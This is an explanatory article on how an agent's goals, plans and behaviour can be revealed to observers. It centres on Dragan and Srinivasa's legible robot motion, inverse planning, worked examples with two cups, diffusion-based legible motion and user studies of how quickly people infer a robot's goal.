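# What interpretability of AI agents should reveal: goals, plans or behaviour, and the legibility of robot motion

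## What could an explanation of an agent reveal?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a robot or program that chooses actions over time. Research on the interpretability of agents studies how people who watch or work beside an agent can understand it. This research comes from robotics, automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions) and the psychology of how people read each other's movements. Some of it reveals the agent's goal, some reveals its plan and some explains its behaviour.

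An explanation of an agent could reveal its goal, its plan or its behaviour, and which of these a person needs depends on the situation. Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table together. The arm begins to reach towards two cups that stand side by side, and the person has perhaps a second to decide which one to pick up. To decide, the person needs to know which cup the arm will grasp. This is the arm's goal, the state or outcome at which it directs its actions. If the person's other hand is resting on the table, they also need to know the arm's plan, its sequence of future actions for reaching the goal. The plan includes whether the arm will pass over the teapot or swing round it, and whether it will push the saucer aside first. The arm's behaviour is the actions it takes, as an observer can see them. A person who is watching doesn't need an explanation to reveal the behaviour,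 but a person who comes back from the sink to find a chipped saucer wants a record of it, and may not care about the goal.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses much the same scene, with a robot hand and two objects. It describes each reach as a trajectory, which is the path of a motion or, for agents that do not move through space, the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is more general than a trajectory because it is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state the agent may be in.

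Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) survey this vocabulary in *Explicability?*. They treat behaviour as one instance of a plan or policy, but add that most of the papers they cover use "plan" for the behaviour itself. The looser usage does little harm unless a plan contains a condition. For example, a robot arm might have a rule to grasp the left cup unless a hand is near it. When no hand comes near, it behaves just like an arm that always grasps the left cup. Someone could watch a hundred such runs and still not know whether it was safe to reach for that cup.

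How an observer interprets any of this depends on the observer's model, meaning what they believe about the agent's goals, abilities, costs and surroundings. Chakraborti and colleagues also include the observer's computational ability, since a sensible plan can still be too long for anyone to follow. When the observer's model differs from the agent's own, the observer will expect a different plan from the one they see.

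### From actions to goals and back

Goals and plans constrain each other only loosely. *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007) illustrates this with a friend in a kitchen. If the friend wants coffee, countless courses of action would lead to it, including designing a new coffee machine or planting a coffee bush in the garden. Conversely, if the friend pours water from a bottle into a cup, the goal might be to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself favours one of these over the rest. An action can also serve two goals at once. In an example from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a head chef sends a cook for two raw eggs, a step towards making both a frittata and a soufflé.

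Csibra and Gergely call the two inferences "action-to-goal" (what is this action for?) and "goal-to-action" (what would achieve this goal?). Both are inverse problems in the mathematical sense. The available information allows many solutions, so the observer needs a further assumption to choose among them. Dragan and Srinivasa base one property of robot motion on each inference. Motion is legible when an observer can infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

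When observers infer an agent's goal from its movement, they seem to rely mostly on the assumption that it acts efficiently. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) studied this assumption in infants in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. The infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, and the experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a straight path. Longer looking in such studies usually means that an event was unexpected, so the jump probably surprised the infants, although it was familiar, because the small circle no longer needed it to reach the large one.

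Csibra and Gergely (1998) formulated the principle of rational action from results like these in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. Under this principle, a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable one available for reaching that goal within the constraints of the situation. An observer who knows any two of the action, goal and situation can work out the third. For example, when one-year-olds see an agent jump on its way to a goal while a screen hides part of the scene, they infer that there is a barrier behind the screen.

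Infants judge efficiency by more than the length of a path. *Teleological understanding of actions*, a later summary by Csibra and Gergely, reports that they also consider the number of steps, and accept a longer detour when the shorter path would mean squeezing through a narrow opening. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) found that infants consider danger too. In that study, 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated agent jump over trenches of different depths. They expected it to choose the less dangerous jump, and inferred which of two goals it preferred from the depth of trench it would risk crossing for each. The jumps themselves were physically identical, so the infants must have judged the danger from the surroundings.

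All this applies fairly well to machines. Infants attribute goals to robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen. According to a rival account, observers read an action by asking what they would be after if they moved that way, but this is hard to do when the actor's body is unlike their own, as a robot arm is. Observers can judge efficiency without sharing the actor's body, but they need some knowledge of what the actor can do and how much effort it takes, and this is where they go wrong. Csibra and Gergely mention infants who expected a human agent to perform a physically impossible action because it looked like the most efficient one. An adult who does not know which way a robot's elbow bends is in a similar position.

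### Inverse planning

Baker and colleagues turned the principle into a calculation. A planner starts from a goal and works out actions. An observer can run the planner in reverse and ask which goal would have made the observed actions a good choice. This is inverse planning, and its core is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

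If the surroundings are held fixed, the probability of a goal, given the actions seen so far, is proportional to how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. Suppose the arm first moves left. The person thinks that an arm heading for the left cup would start that way 60 per cent of the time, and an arm heading for the right cup 20 per cent of the time. If both cups were equally likely beforehand, the left cup now has a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. But if the person knows that this robot takes the right cup three times out of four, the products are 0.6 × 0.25 for the left cup and 0.2 × 0.75 for the right. Both equal 0.15, so after seeing the movement the person considers the two cups equally likely.

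The principle of rational action supplies the term P(actions | goal). In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step straight ahead cost 1, a diagonal step cost √2 and standing still cost 1, until the agent reached its goal. The model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is minus the expected cost of getting to the goal via that action. β sets how strictly the agent optimises. The higher it is, the less often the agent leaves the best path and the more strongly a small detour counts as evidence against a goal. When β is low, the observer treats detours as noise.

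To predict the next action, the observer then combines the two directions of inference. For each possible goal, the observer multiplies the probability of an action given that goal by how probable the goal now seems, then adds up the results. A person can therefore sometimes predict the next movement well without knowing the goal, for example when the paths to both cups start by going round the teapot.

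To compare the model with people, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot crossing a room with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Sometimes the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot ignored the gap and went round the wall, people rated B as less likely, apparently because a dot heading for B would have gone through. When there was no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same movement. So people were comparing the dot's path with other paths it could have taken.

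A model in which the agent may occasionally change its goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model in which the goal stays fixed. A spot check against a simple rule, based only on the direction of the dot's latest step, gave 0.96, so the 0.97 is only weak support for the more complex model. Most of the animations did not separate the models. In those that did, the dot's recent steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but an earlier detour favoured A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B in these cases, while the simple rule gave them about the same rating. In a second experiment, participants saw the whole path before judging what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model's correlation fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model's was 0.95.

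These fits are good, but they come from small groups in a very simple world. The experimenters had also told everyone in advance that the dots were intelligent aliens and that the letters marked the places they moved towards. The results therefore concern how people choose among known goals. They don't show how well people would notice that an agent had an unlisted goal or no goal.

### Is a goal a pattern or a cause?

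So far we have treated a goal as something an observer attributes. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is anything more to it, though they have mostly argued about beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988). On this view, the arm's goal is the left cup if attributing that goal predicts its movements well.

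Dennett answers the obvious objection that this would let anything count as a rational agent, even a lectern that desires to stay where it is. He argues that attributing this desire to the lectern gains us nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay there and tailored the desire to fit. The stance is useful with a chess computer because it lets an observer who knows nothing about the circuits narrow dozens of legal moves to a handful of likely ones. On this account, adopting the stance is a choice, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

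The rival view places beliefs and desires inside the system. To believe something, on this view, is to have a representation of it in the head that helps to cause what one does. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are among its best-known defenders. By extension, a goal is an internal state that drives behaviour, and one could in principle find it by looking inside the system.

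The two views give the same answer about most agents most of the time, but they disagree when different goals would explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot arm always grasps the right-hand of two cups on a table. Its goal may be the right-hand cup, or its goal may be the left-hand cup and a reversed camera image gives it a false belief about where the cups are. Both interpretations predict every movement the arm makes at this table. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may do about equally well, and holds that both patterns are then really there in the behaviour. If goals are internal causes, however, at most one interpretation is right, and the way to find out is to examine the program. This is easy with a conventional robot, because an engineer typed the goal in. It is much harder with an agent that acquired its dispositions through training, so researchers have had to devise measures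 of goal-directedness, which is how far the pursuit of a given goal accounts for what the agent does.

Naming an agent's goal does not require assuming that the agent has a mind, so the person at the table can manage with the outcome alone. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites an outcome that justifies the crossing, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" cites a mental state that came before it. They think infants begin with the first kind of explanation and only later attribute a desire for the outcome to the agent.

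### Acting to be understood and stating an explanation

An agent can inform its observer through its actions. Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot's hand curve away from the object it is not going to take, which makes the motion less direct but the goal clearer. The robot uses a model of how the observer infers goals to choose a movement that will lead the observer to the right conclusion. In terms of Bayes' rule, it picks actions that would be probable under its true goal and improbable under the others.

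A robot can instead state an explanation, in words or on a screen, which changes other parts of the observer's calculation. Saying "I am taking the left cup" directly changes the probability the observer assigns to that goal. Saying "My elbow does not bend that way" changes the observer's model of the robot, and therefore the probability of every action under every goal.

Acting doesn't require the person to stop and listen, and it suits decisions that someone must make within a second. But it makes the agent somewhat less efficient, and it works only if the observer can make sense of the movement with the model they already have. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that doesn't meet this condition. The straight route to its goal looks best to observers, but the robot has a protruding arm that might hit the wall, so the longer route is safer. To an observer who hasn't considered the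 arm, the detour looks like a mistake or a sign of some other goal. The robot can take the straight route and risk hitting the wall, or it can tell the observer about the arm.

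## How can a robot's motion reveal its goal?

Most research on legible motion uses the definitions in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which models an observer's inferences as two functions. The action-to-goal function maps the part of the trajectory seen so far to a goal. Motion is more legible the sooner the observer can confidently infer the correct goal from it. The goal-to-action function maps a goal to the whole trajectory the observer expects, and motion is more predictable when it is closer to that trajectory.

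Dragan and colleagues argue that moving as people expect and making intentions clear are different properties of a robot's motion, and that they often conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that the first would ensure the second. In a later paper, Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting. We make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but a friend who opened our diary would expect the usual scrawl. Similarly, when a robot arm has two cups in front of it, people would expect it to reach straight for one, but for much of its length that motion could also be the start of a reach for the other.

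There is no conflict when only one goal could explain the expected movement. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor with a possible destination at each end. A robot that drives straight towards one end is moving as expected, and it clearly isn't heading for the other.

### From a cost to a probability

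To turn these definitions into something a robot can calculate, Dragan and Srinivasa start with a cost function, C, which assigns lower numbers to trajectories that look more efficient to the observer. These may not be the easiest trajectories for the robot's motors. C could measure only the length of the path, or also account for the arm's posture and the direction of the robot's gaze.

If people expect efficient movement, the most predictable trajectory from a start S to a goal G is the one with the lowest cost:

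predictable trajectory = the ξ from S to G that minimises C[ξ]

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for a trajectory. An observer would hardly be astonished by a path that differed from this one by a centimetre, so other trajectories should be possible but less likely. Dragan and Srinivasa make the probability fall exponentially with cost:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(−C[ξ])

Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond what is known. The same expression, exp(−C[ξ]), serves as a predictability score between 0 and 1. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how well people can read robots, scores predictability similarly, by the average log-probability per step of the finished trajectory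 given its actual goal.

Legibility is harder to model because the observer has seen only part of the movement. Suppose the hand has travelled from S to a point Q. Bayes' rule requires the probability of that partial movement under each possible goal. For a goal G, Dragan and Srinivasa define this probability as the fraction of trajectories from S to G, each weighted by its probability, that begin with the movement seen so far.

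Nobody can add up infinitely many continuations one by one. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore approximate each total by a constant times exp(−cost) for the cheapest trajectory in the set. This is Laplace's method, and it works well when the cost is roughly quadratic. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G, the result is:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The numerator contains the cost of reaching G by way of the movement seen so far, and the denominator contains the cost of the best route from the start to G. A goal therefore loses probability to the extent that the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it. Dividing by the total over all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

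This last step cancels the cost of the movement so far, C[S→Q], because it is the same whichever goal the observer is considering. That leaves V_G(S) − V_G(Q), which is how much nearer, in cost, the hand has come to each goal. The formula therefore gives the same answer whether the hand went directly to Q or made a loop on the way, although a person at the table would probably react to the loop.

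The legibility score then averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement. A common choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls to zero at the end. Early information is more useful to the person clearing the table, who gains little from learning which cup the arm is reaching for once the arm is already holding it.

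### Two cups in numbers

In a made-up example that illustrates the formulas, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the right-hand of two cups, which are at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). The observer initially considers the cups equally likely and judges efficiency by path length, which the planner in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) also uses in its legibility formula. Both cups are √17, or about 4.12, from the start, so the V_G(S) terms cancel too and only the remaining distance to each cup matters.

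On the straight path to the right-hand cup, the hand passes through (0.25, 1). The right-hand cup is then 3.09 away and the left-hand cup 3.25. The probability of the right-hand cup is

1 / (1 + exp(−(3.25 − 3.09))) = 0.54

A quarter of the way through the reach, the observer can do little better than chance. Suppose instead that the hand first moves diagonally to (1, 1) and then goes straight up to the cup. At (1, 1), the remaining distances are 3.00 and 3.61, and the probability that the cup is the goal is 0.65. The whole path is 4.41 long instead of 4.12, about 7 per cent longer.

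The detour also has a higher legibility score than the straight path. Suppose the hand moves up by one unit per second, so that either reach takes four seconds, and we check the probability after one, two and three seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path the probabilities are 0.54, 0.61 and 0.73, and their weighted average is 0.59. On the detour they are 0.65, 0.70 and 0.77, and the weighted average is 0.68.

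These gains look modest because this observer is very tolerant of wasted movement. Even when the hand reaches the right-hand cup, the formula gives that cup a probability of at most 0.88, because the left-hand cup is only 2 units away. Multiplying every cost by 5 represents an observer who is less tolerant of wasted movement. The table includes two longer detours for comparison.

| The hand goes via | Length of whole path | Probability of the true goal at that point | The same, with costs multiplied by 5 |
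|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), the straight path | 4.12 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) | 4.41 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| (3, 1) | 6.77 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| (10, 1) | 19.54 | 0.87 | over 0.999 |

The 7 per cent detour makes the stricter observer nearly certain of the robot's goal, but only somewhat improves the more tolerant observer's already good guess. The robot and the cups are the same in the last two columns, so the benefit of a detour depends heavily on what we assume about the person watching.

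The multiplier plays the same role as β in Baker and colleagues' model, setting how strictly the observer expects the agent to optimise. Goyal and colleagues use the same formula but divide the cost by λ, which they interpret as the pedestrian's inattention, so multiplying costs by 5 is the same as setting λ to 0.2. As λ grows, the pedestrian's belief approaches an even split between the possibilities, and as λ approaches zero, the pedestrian becomes certain of whichever intention fits best. The same high λ could describe a pedestrian who is looking at their phone or one who is watching closely but expects robots to be clumsy.

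The size of the scene matters for a similar reason. If the cups and the starting point were all five times further apart, the same person would find the goal easier to infer. Dragan and Srinivasa find the same effect in their example, where a shorter reach needs more exaggeration to make an observer equally confident about the goal.

### Why the robot exaggerates

The score rates a trajectory that somebody has already drawn. To produce one, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, use gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly changes something in the direction that raises its score fastest. They represent the trajectory as a list of points and start from the most predictable trajectory. At each iteration, the algorithm works out how a small shift of each point would change the legibility score and then moves the points accordingly:

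new trajectory = old trajectory + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient of the legibility score

The number η keeps the steps small. The matrix M spreads each local change along the rest of the trajectory, so that the path bends smoothly. C is half the squared speed, added up over the movement. With this choice of C, the movement that minimizes it is a straight line at constant speed, and V_G has a simple formula, which makes the calculation fast.

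When the true goal is on the right, the path begins to bulge to the right. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, emphasises that nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate in this way. Exaggeration is one of the twelve classic principles of Disney animation, and earlier roboticists had built such principles into their robots' movements by hand.

The example of the two cups shows why the path bulges. If the hand is at (0.25, 1) and shifts slightly to the right, it gets closer to the right-hand cup and further from the left-hand one, and both changes make the right-hand cup more probable. Past x = 1, a further shift to the right takes the hand away from both cups, but the distance to the left-hand cup grows faster, so the probability of the right-hand cup still rises. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two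 ways to raise the probability of the true goal. A path can look more like a path to that goal or less like a path to any other.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the bulge grows when the candidate objects are closer together, because the straight reach is then more ambiguous. The choice of f(t) moves the bulge earlier or later in the reach. If C includes a penalty for passing near an obstacle, the most predictable path keeps well clear of it, but the optimiser may push the hand closer to the obstacle than anyone would expect, because doing so separates the two goals. The algorithm can also settle on a path that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different path would score better.

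If the robot wants a third cup that stands between the other two, exaggeration doesn't help. Dragan and Srinivasa find that the most legible path to the middle goal is the predictable one. We can check this by adding a cup at (0, 4) and using the stricter observer. When the hand is at (0, 1), on the direct path, the middle cup has a probability of 0.38. If the hand swerves to (0.5, 1), this falls to 0.31, and the right-hand cup rises to 0.57. A swerve to the left has the mirror-image effect. Moving away from one neighbour brings the hand closer to the other, so no movement singles out the middle cup. Motion alone may not be enough in a crowded scene, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that a robot yield or ask if it can't resolve an ambiguity by moving.

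### How far is too far?

The probability of the right-hand cup keeps rising as the hand moves past x = 1, however far it goes. In the table, the path via (10, 1) is nearly five times as long as necessary, and the score still improves. With path length as the cost, the gains dwindle because the difference between the two remaining distances can never exceed 2. With squared speed, the difference between the remaining costs has no such limit. It grows in proportion to the distance the hand has moved to the right, so the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a two-goal scene with this cost, the gradient points away from the other goal at every finite distance. If the optimiser isn't stopped, the path's cost and unpredictability grow without limit.

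No one would see such a path as an especially clear reach for a cup. They might think that the robot had broken down or was doing something else. The formula excludes these conclusions because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. The cost of the movement so far also cancels out, since it is the same for every goal, so the cost of a wild detour doesn't make any of them less probable.

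Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is to optimise legibility only among trajectories whose cost stays below a limit:

maximise legibility(ξ), subject to C[ξ] ≤ β

This β is an upper limit on cost and is unrelated to the β of Baker and colleagues. Dragan and Srinivasa call the set of trajectories within the limit a trust region, the region where they are willing to trust their model of the observer. In the example with two cups, a limit of 4.5 would allow the detour via (1, 1) but not the one via (3, 1).

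While the path's cost is below the ceiling, the algorithm works as before. Once the cost reaches the ceiling, the algorithm removes the part of each step that would raise it and keeps the rest, so the path can still change shape without raising its cost. This is the same as following the gradient of legibility minus λC, where λ (unrelated to the λ for inattention) is a penalty on cost that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. A designer could instead fix the penalty in advance, but a ceiling is easier to interpret because it directly limits how inefficient the robot's motion can be.

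The mathematics does not determine the value of β, so Dragan and Srinivasa looked for it in tests on people, whose guesses about the robot's goal stopped improving once β passed a certain level. They also suggest learning β from the particular user, or setting it according to how ambiguous the straight path is.

The trust region is a sensible precaution, but, as Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge, it doesn't change the model of the observer. Adding "neither cup" to the list of goals would fix the model more directly. But this would require a description of how a robot with an unknown purpose tends to move, and it is unclear how anyone would know this.

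In practice, it is difficult to find the C that a given observer has in mind, because people disagree about what counts as efficient for an unfamiliar robot. The robot must also calculate V_G, the lowest value of C over the remaining paths to the goal, for every candidate goal. This is easy for a point moving across an empty plane, but for an arm with many joints reaching around obstacles, calculating each value requires solving a planning problem.

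### Learning legible motion from examples

Engineers can avoid writing down C and V_G by training a system on recorded movements. Recent systems do this with diffusion models. Engineers add random noise to the recorded movements and train a neural network to remove it. The trained network can then generate new robot movements from pure noise.

*Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) adapted this method to legibility. Its data contained several ways of reaching each goal, some wide and easy to read and others direct. As the network removes noise, it makes one prediction for the true goal and another for the competing goal, and the system steers towards the first and away from the second. The steering is strongest at the start of the movement and then fades. The fading was important because it let the robot still reach its goals reliably while moving as legibly as possible.

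Legibility Diffuser is designed to produce the most legible movement in its data. But efficiency may matter more when a robot has little time, and ambiguity may be useful when it plays against an opponent. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) therefore made the degree of legibility adjustable in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*. They generated many varied curves from a start to a goal and scored each one with a simplified goal probability that depends only on the hand's position, with earlier positions counting more. They then ranked the curves for each set of targets and converted the ranks into labels from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible).

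One diffusion model learned to generate a coarse path for any requested label, and another learned to convert that path into robot actions. The labels are ranks, so 0 marks the middle curve in the collection. Shi and colleagues treat this curve as the most predictable movement, but the ranking does not guarantee that an observer would expect it.

Shi and colleagues tested the system in simulation, on a task in which a robot reaches for one of two blocks. With the label set to 1, the system did about as well as Legibility Diffuser. On a measure that increases with distance from the wrong block, it scored 3.88 for one of the targets in the three-dimensional version, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser, 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion policy and 3.94 for the most legible curves in the data. The robot always reached its block. When they moved the label from −1 to 1, their own measure of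 legibility improved smoothly. These results show that the label changes the shape of the movements as intended. However, nobody watched the movements and guessed the goal, so we don't know whether a person would notice the difference between, say, 0.3 and 0.6.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) describe a system that chooses between legible and efficient motion according to the scene. The system draws an ellipse that covers the area between the robot and its goal and extends around the goal. If another candidate goal falls inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and moves the robot legibly. Otherwise, the robot takes the efficient path. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations per task and then left it unchanged. Two small add-on networks learned the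 styles, one from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other from the most efficient fifth.

In ambiguous block-reaching scenes, this system kept less distance from the wrong block than Legibility Diffuser did (0.70 against 0.89 on a scale normalised to the training data) but was much more efficient (0.43 against 0.13). In unambiguous scenes, its efficiency was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary policy and 0.31 for Legibility Diffuser. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild Legibility Diffuser because its code was not available, so their version may perform worse than the original. They also ran their system on a real arm, where it took about five seconds on average to produce a movement, which is too slow for a person who has a second to choose a cup. They, too, have not yet tested the movements on observers.

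A system that imitates recorded movements is unlikely to head towards (10, 1), because nobody demonstrated that. The data therefore partly serves as a trust region. But it also limits legibility. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues note that their system will probably never be more legible than the demonstrations it learned from. That limit depends on who made the demonstrations. Both the 2025 and the 2026 systems learned from program-generated curves, so their data reflects what is geometrically possible more than what people find natural.

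### Revealing something other than a destination

In all these formulas, G can stand for any outcome an observer might want to infer. Goyal and colleagues argue that a pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway wants to know which side it will pass on and has little interest in its final destination. In one version of their controller, they replaced the destination with two artificial targets, to the left and right of the hallway's end, and had the robot make its chosen side legible. The robot replanned 20 times a second, each time comparing 250 possible movements over the next three seconds. People walked more smoothly past this robot than past one that made its destination legible.

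The planner by Yammanuru and colleagues calculates a separate legibility score for each observer, using only the part of the path that person can see. A robot may therefore do well to wait until an observer can see it before making its clearest movement.

Shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot steer an arm together, changes the problem more. These systems help people with motor impairments pick things up or feed themselves. The person pushes a joystick, and the robot infers which object they want and helps move the arm to it. The robot can reveal only its belief about the person's goal, because it has no goal of its own. If a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help towards the tissue looks much like help towards the cup. The person cannot tell whether the robot has inferred the right object, so they keep steering or discover its mistake too late.

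Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot reveal this belief by the way it helps. It updates the probability of each object after every push of the joystick, using the same kind of inverse planning that observers apply to robots. It then takes the likeliest object, θ*, and scores each movement a it could make next:

L(a) = log P(a | θ*) − log P(a | the most easily confused alternative)

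Here P(a | θ) is the probability that a person who wanted object θ would make movement a. A score near zero means the movement would suit either object, and a negative score means it would suit the wrong one better. The robot chooses the movement with the highest value of λL(a) + Q(a), where Q rewards getting closer to the object and λ sets how much clarity matters. Because the score covers a single step, the robot can recalculate it 30 times a second as the person changes course. To score a whole trajectory, the robot would have to know in advance what the person was going to do.

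The system also adjusts how much control the person and the robot each have. The robot's share grows only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, set at 0.6 in the experiments, and it grows further as the arm approaches the object. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. The direction of the movement therefore indicates the robot's estimate of what the person wants, and a firmer movement indicates higher confidence in that estimate.

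Twenty people tried the system in a two-dimensional simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and participants said whether the robot had understood what they wanted and which target it had inferred. With λ at 0, which is ordinary shared autonomy, they said the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials and correctly named the target it had inferred in 54 per cent, close to chance. Both figures rose to 96 per cent with λ at 5 and 99 per cent with λ at 10. Participants also pushed the joystick less at these higher values.

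People did not always welcome clearer motion. As the robot's motion became clearer, ratings of how intuitive it was rose from 3.9 out of 10 to 6.7 and then 8.35. Ratings of how well the collaboration went rose from 4.25 to 7.0 but stayed there at the highest setting, where some participants found the robot too assertive.

In a second study, 15 people steered a real six-jointed arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The legible version raised the rating for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and cut joystick effort by 27 per cent, but reaching the box took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, the reduced effort seems to matter more than the extra time.

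The high figures from the simulation don't show that participants got better at telling the robot's right inferences from its wrong ones, because Liu and colleagues did not directly test cases in which the robot was confident and wrong. A participant who just became more inclined to believe that the robot had understood would also score well. Legible help ought to be most valuable when the robot is wrong, since the person could see at once that the arm was heading for the cup and correct it. But a confident robot also takes a larger share of the control, so the same design could make its mistakes harder to resist as well as easier to see.

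## Do people infer the goal sooner from legible motion?

People who watch a robot reach for one of two objects tend to identify the target sooner when the motion is legible, though usually not by much. With a long row of cups or an awkward camera angle, a straight reach can work as well or better. In a comparison on a four-legged robot, people learned far more from text and speech than from body movement.

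### Guessing the goal from a video

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their formulas on 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each video showed a simulated dot, a person, or HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character had one motion that scored higher on the predictability formula and one that scored higher on the legibility formula. Dragan and Srinivasa slowed the videos down, kept HERB's elbow and fingers the same in both versions, and cropped out the person's head so that viewers couldn't follow their gaze.

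Some of the participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal and said which object it was. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible motions averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guesses at random moments would average 2.5. So people could infer the goal fairly well from both kinds of motion, and somewhat better from the legible kind. The effect was small, with the type of motion accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores (eta squared = .02). This may be partly because the motions differed little in legibility even in theory. HERB's legible reach scored 0.67 on the legibility formula and its predictable reach 0.63.

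The gain was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the person. When the person exaggerated the motion, participants still usually named the right object, but they waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that we have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slight oddity makes us hesitate.

Other participants judged predictability. They saw the character before it moved, drew the path they expected it to take to a known goal, then watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched that path. On average, the predictable motions scored 0.8 higher, another small effect. The difference held for the dot. The paper says it also held for the person, but the p-value printed for that result (0.28) would not support this and is probably a misprint. The difference did not hold for HERB, whose curved, legible reach people found at least as expected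 as the straight one. Their drawings for HERB mixed straight lines and curves.

To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people with no technical background how they expected HERB to reach for the object. They got five different answers:

- The hand would come round from the right, because it was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object.
- It would come from the right because a robot would be more careful than a person.
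- The arm was too stiff to reach naturally, so it would move one joint at a time, in two straight segments.
- The hand would come down from above, because that would suit its shape.
- The robot would push against the other object to help it grasp the right one.

All five seem to have expected HERB to act sensibly, in line with the principle of rational action, but they disagreed about what would be sensible for a robot with that body. This disagreement is a problem for the formulas because they rely on a single cost function, C. Dragan and Srinivasa used a C that favours straight reaches, which did not match what these people expected, and no other single C would have matched all five.

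HERB's legible motion still helped people guess the goal, possibly because anyone who expected the hand to come round from the right would have taken a bulge to the right as good evidence for the right-hand object. If so, the planner had the wrong C, but the error happened to favour the same movement. Designers can't count on that with another robot. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning C from each observer's own demonstrations, or letting people get used to the robot. Their early results suggest that familiarity helps, but much less when the robot's C is unnatural.

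### How much exaggeration helps

A second experiment varied the size of the trust region, the limit β on how inefficient a legible path may become. Dragan and Srinivasa made seven versions of the dot's motion, one with the straight path and six with values of β that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people and analysed the answers of 297, each of whom saw one version in a slow, 28-second video.

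Every version with a limit of 20 or more was more legible than the straight path, and average legibility peaked at a limit of 40. The effect was much larger than in the first experiment, with an eta squared of .2. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the score to fall past 40, but it levelled off, which on its own would suggest that even very large detours do no harm.

But most viewers of the more exaggerated versions stopped the video near the beginning, before the detour had gone far, and others waited until near the end. The score therefore provided little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the whole first half of either the straight path, the version with a limit of 40, or the version with a limit of 320. They named the goal, rated their confidence, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither object.

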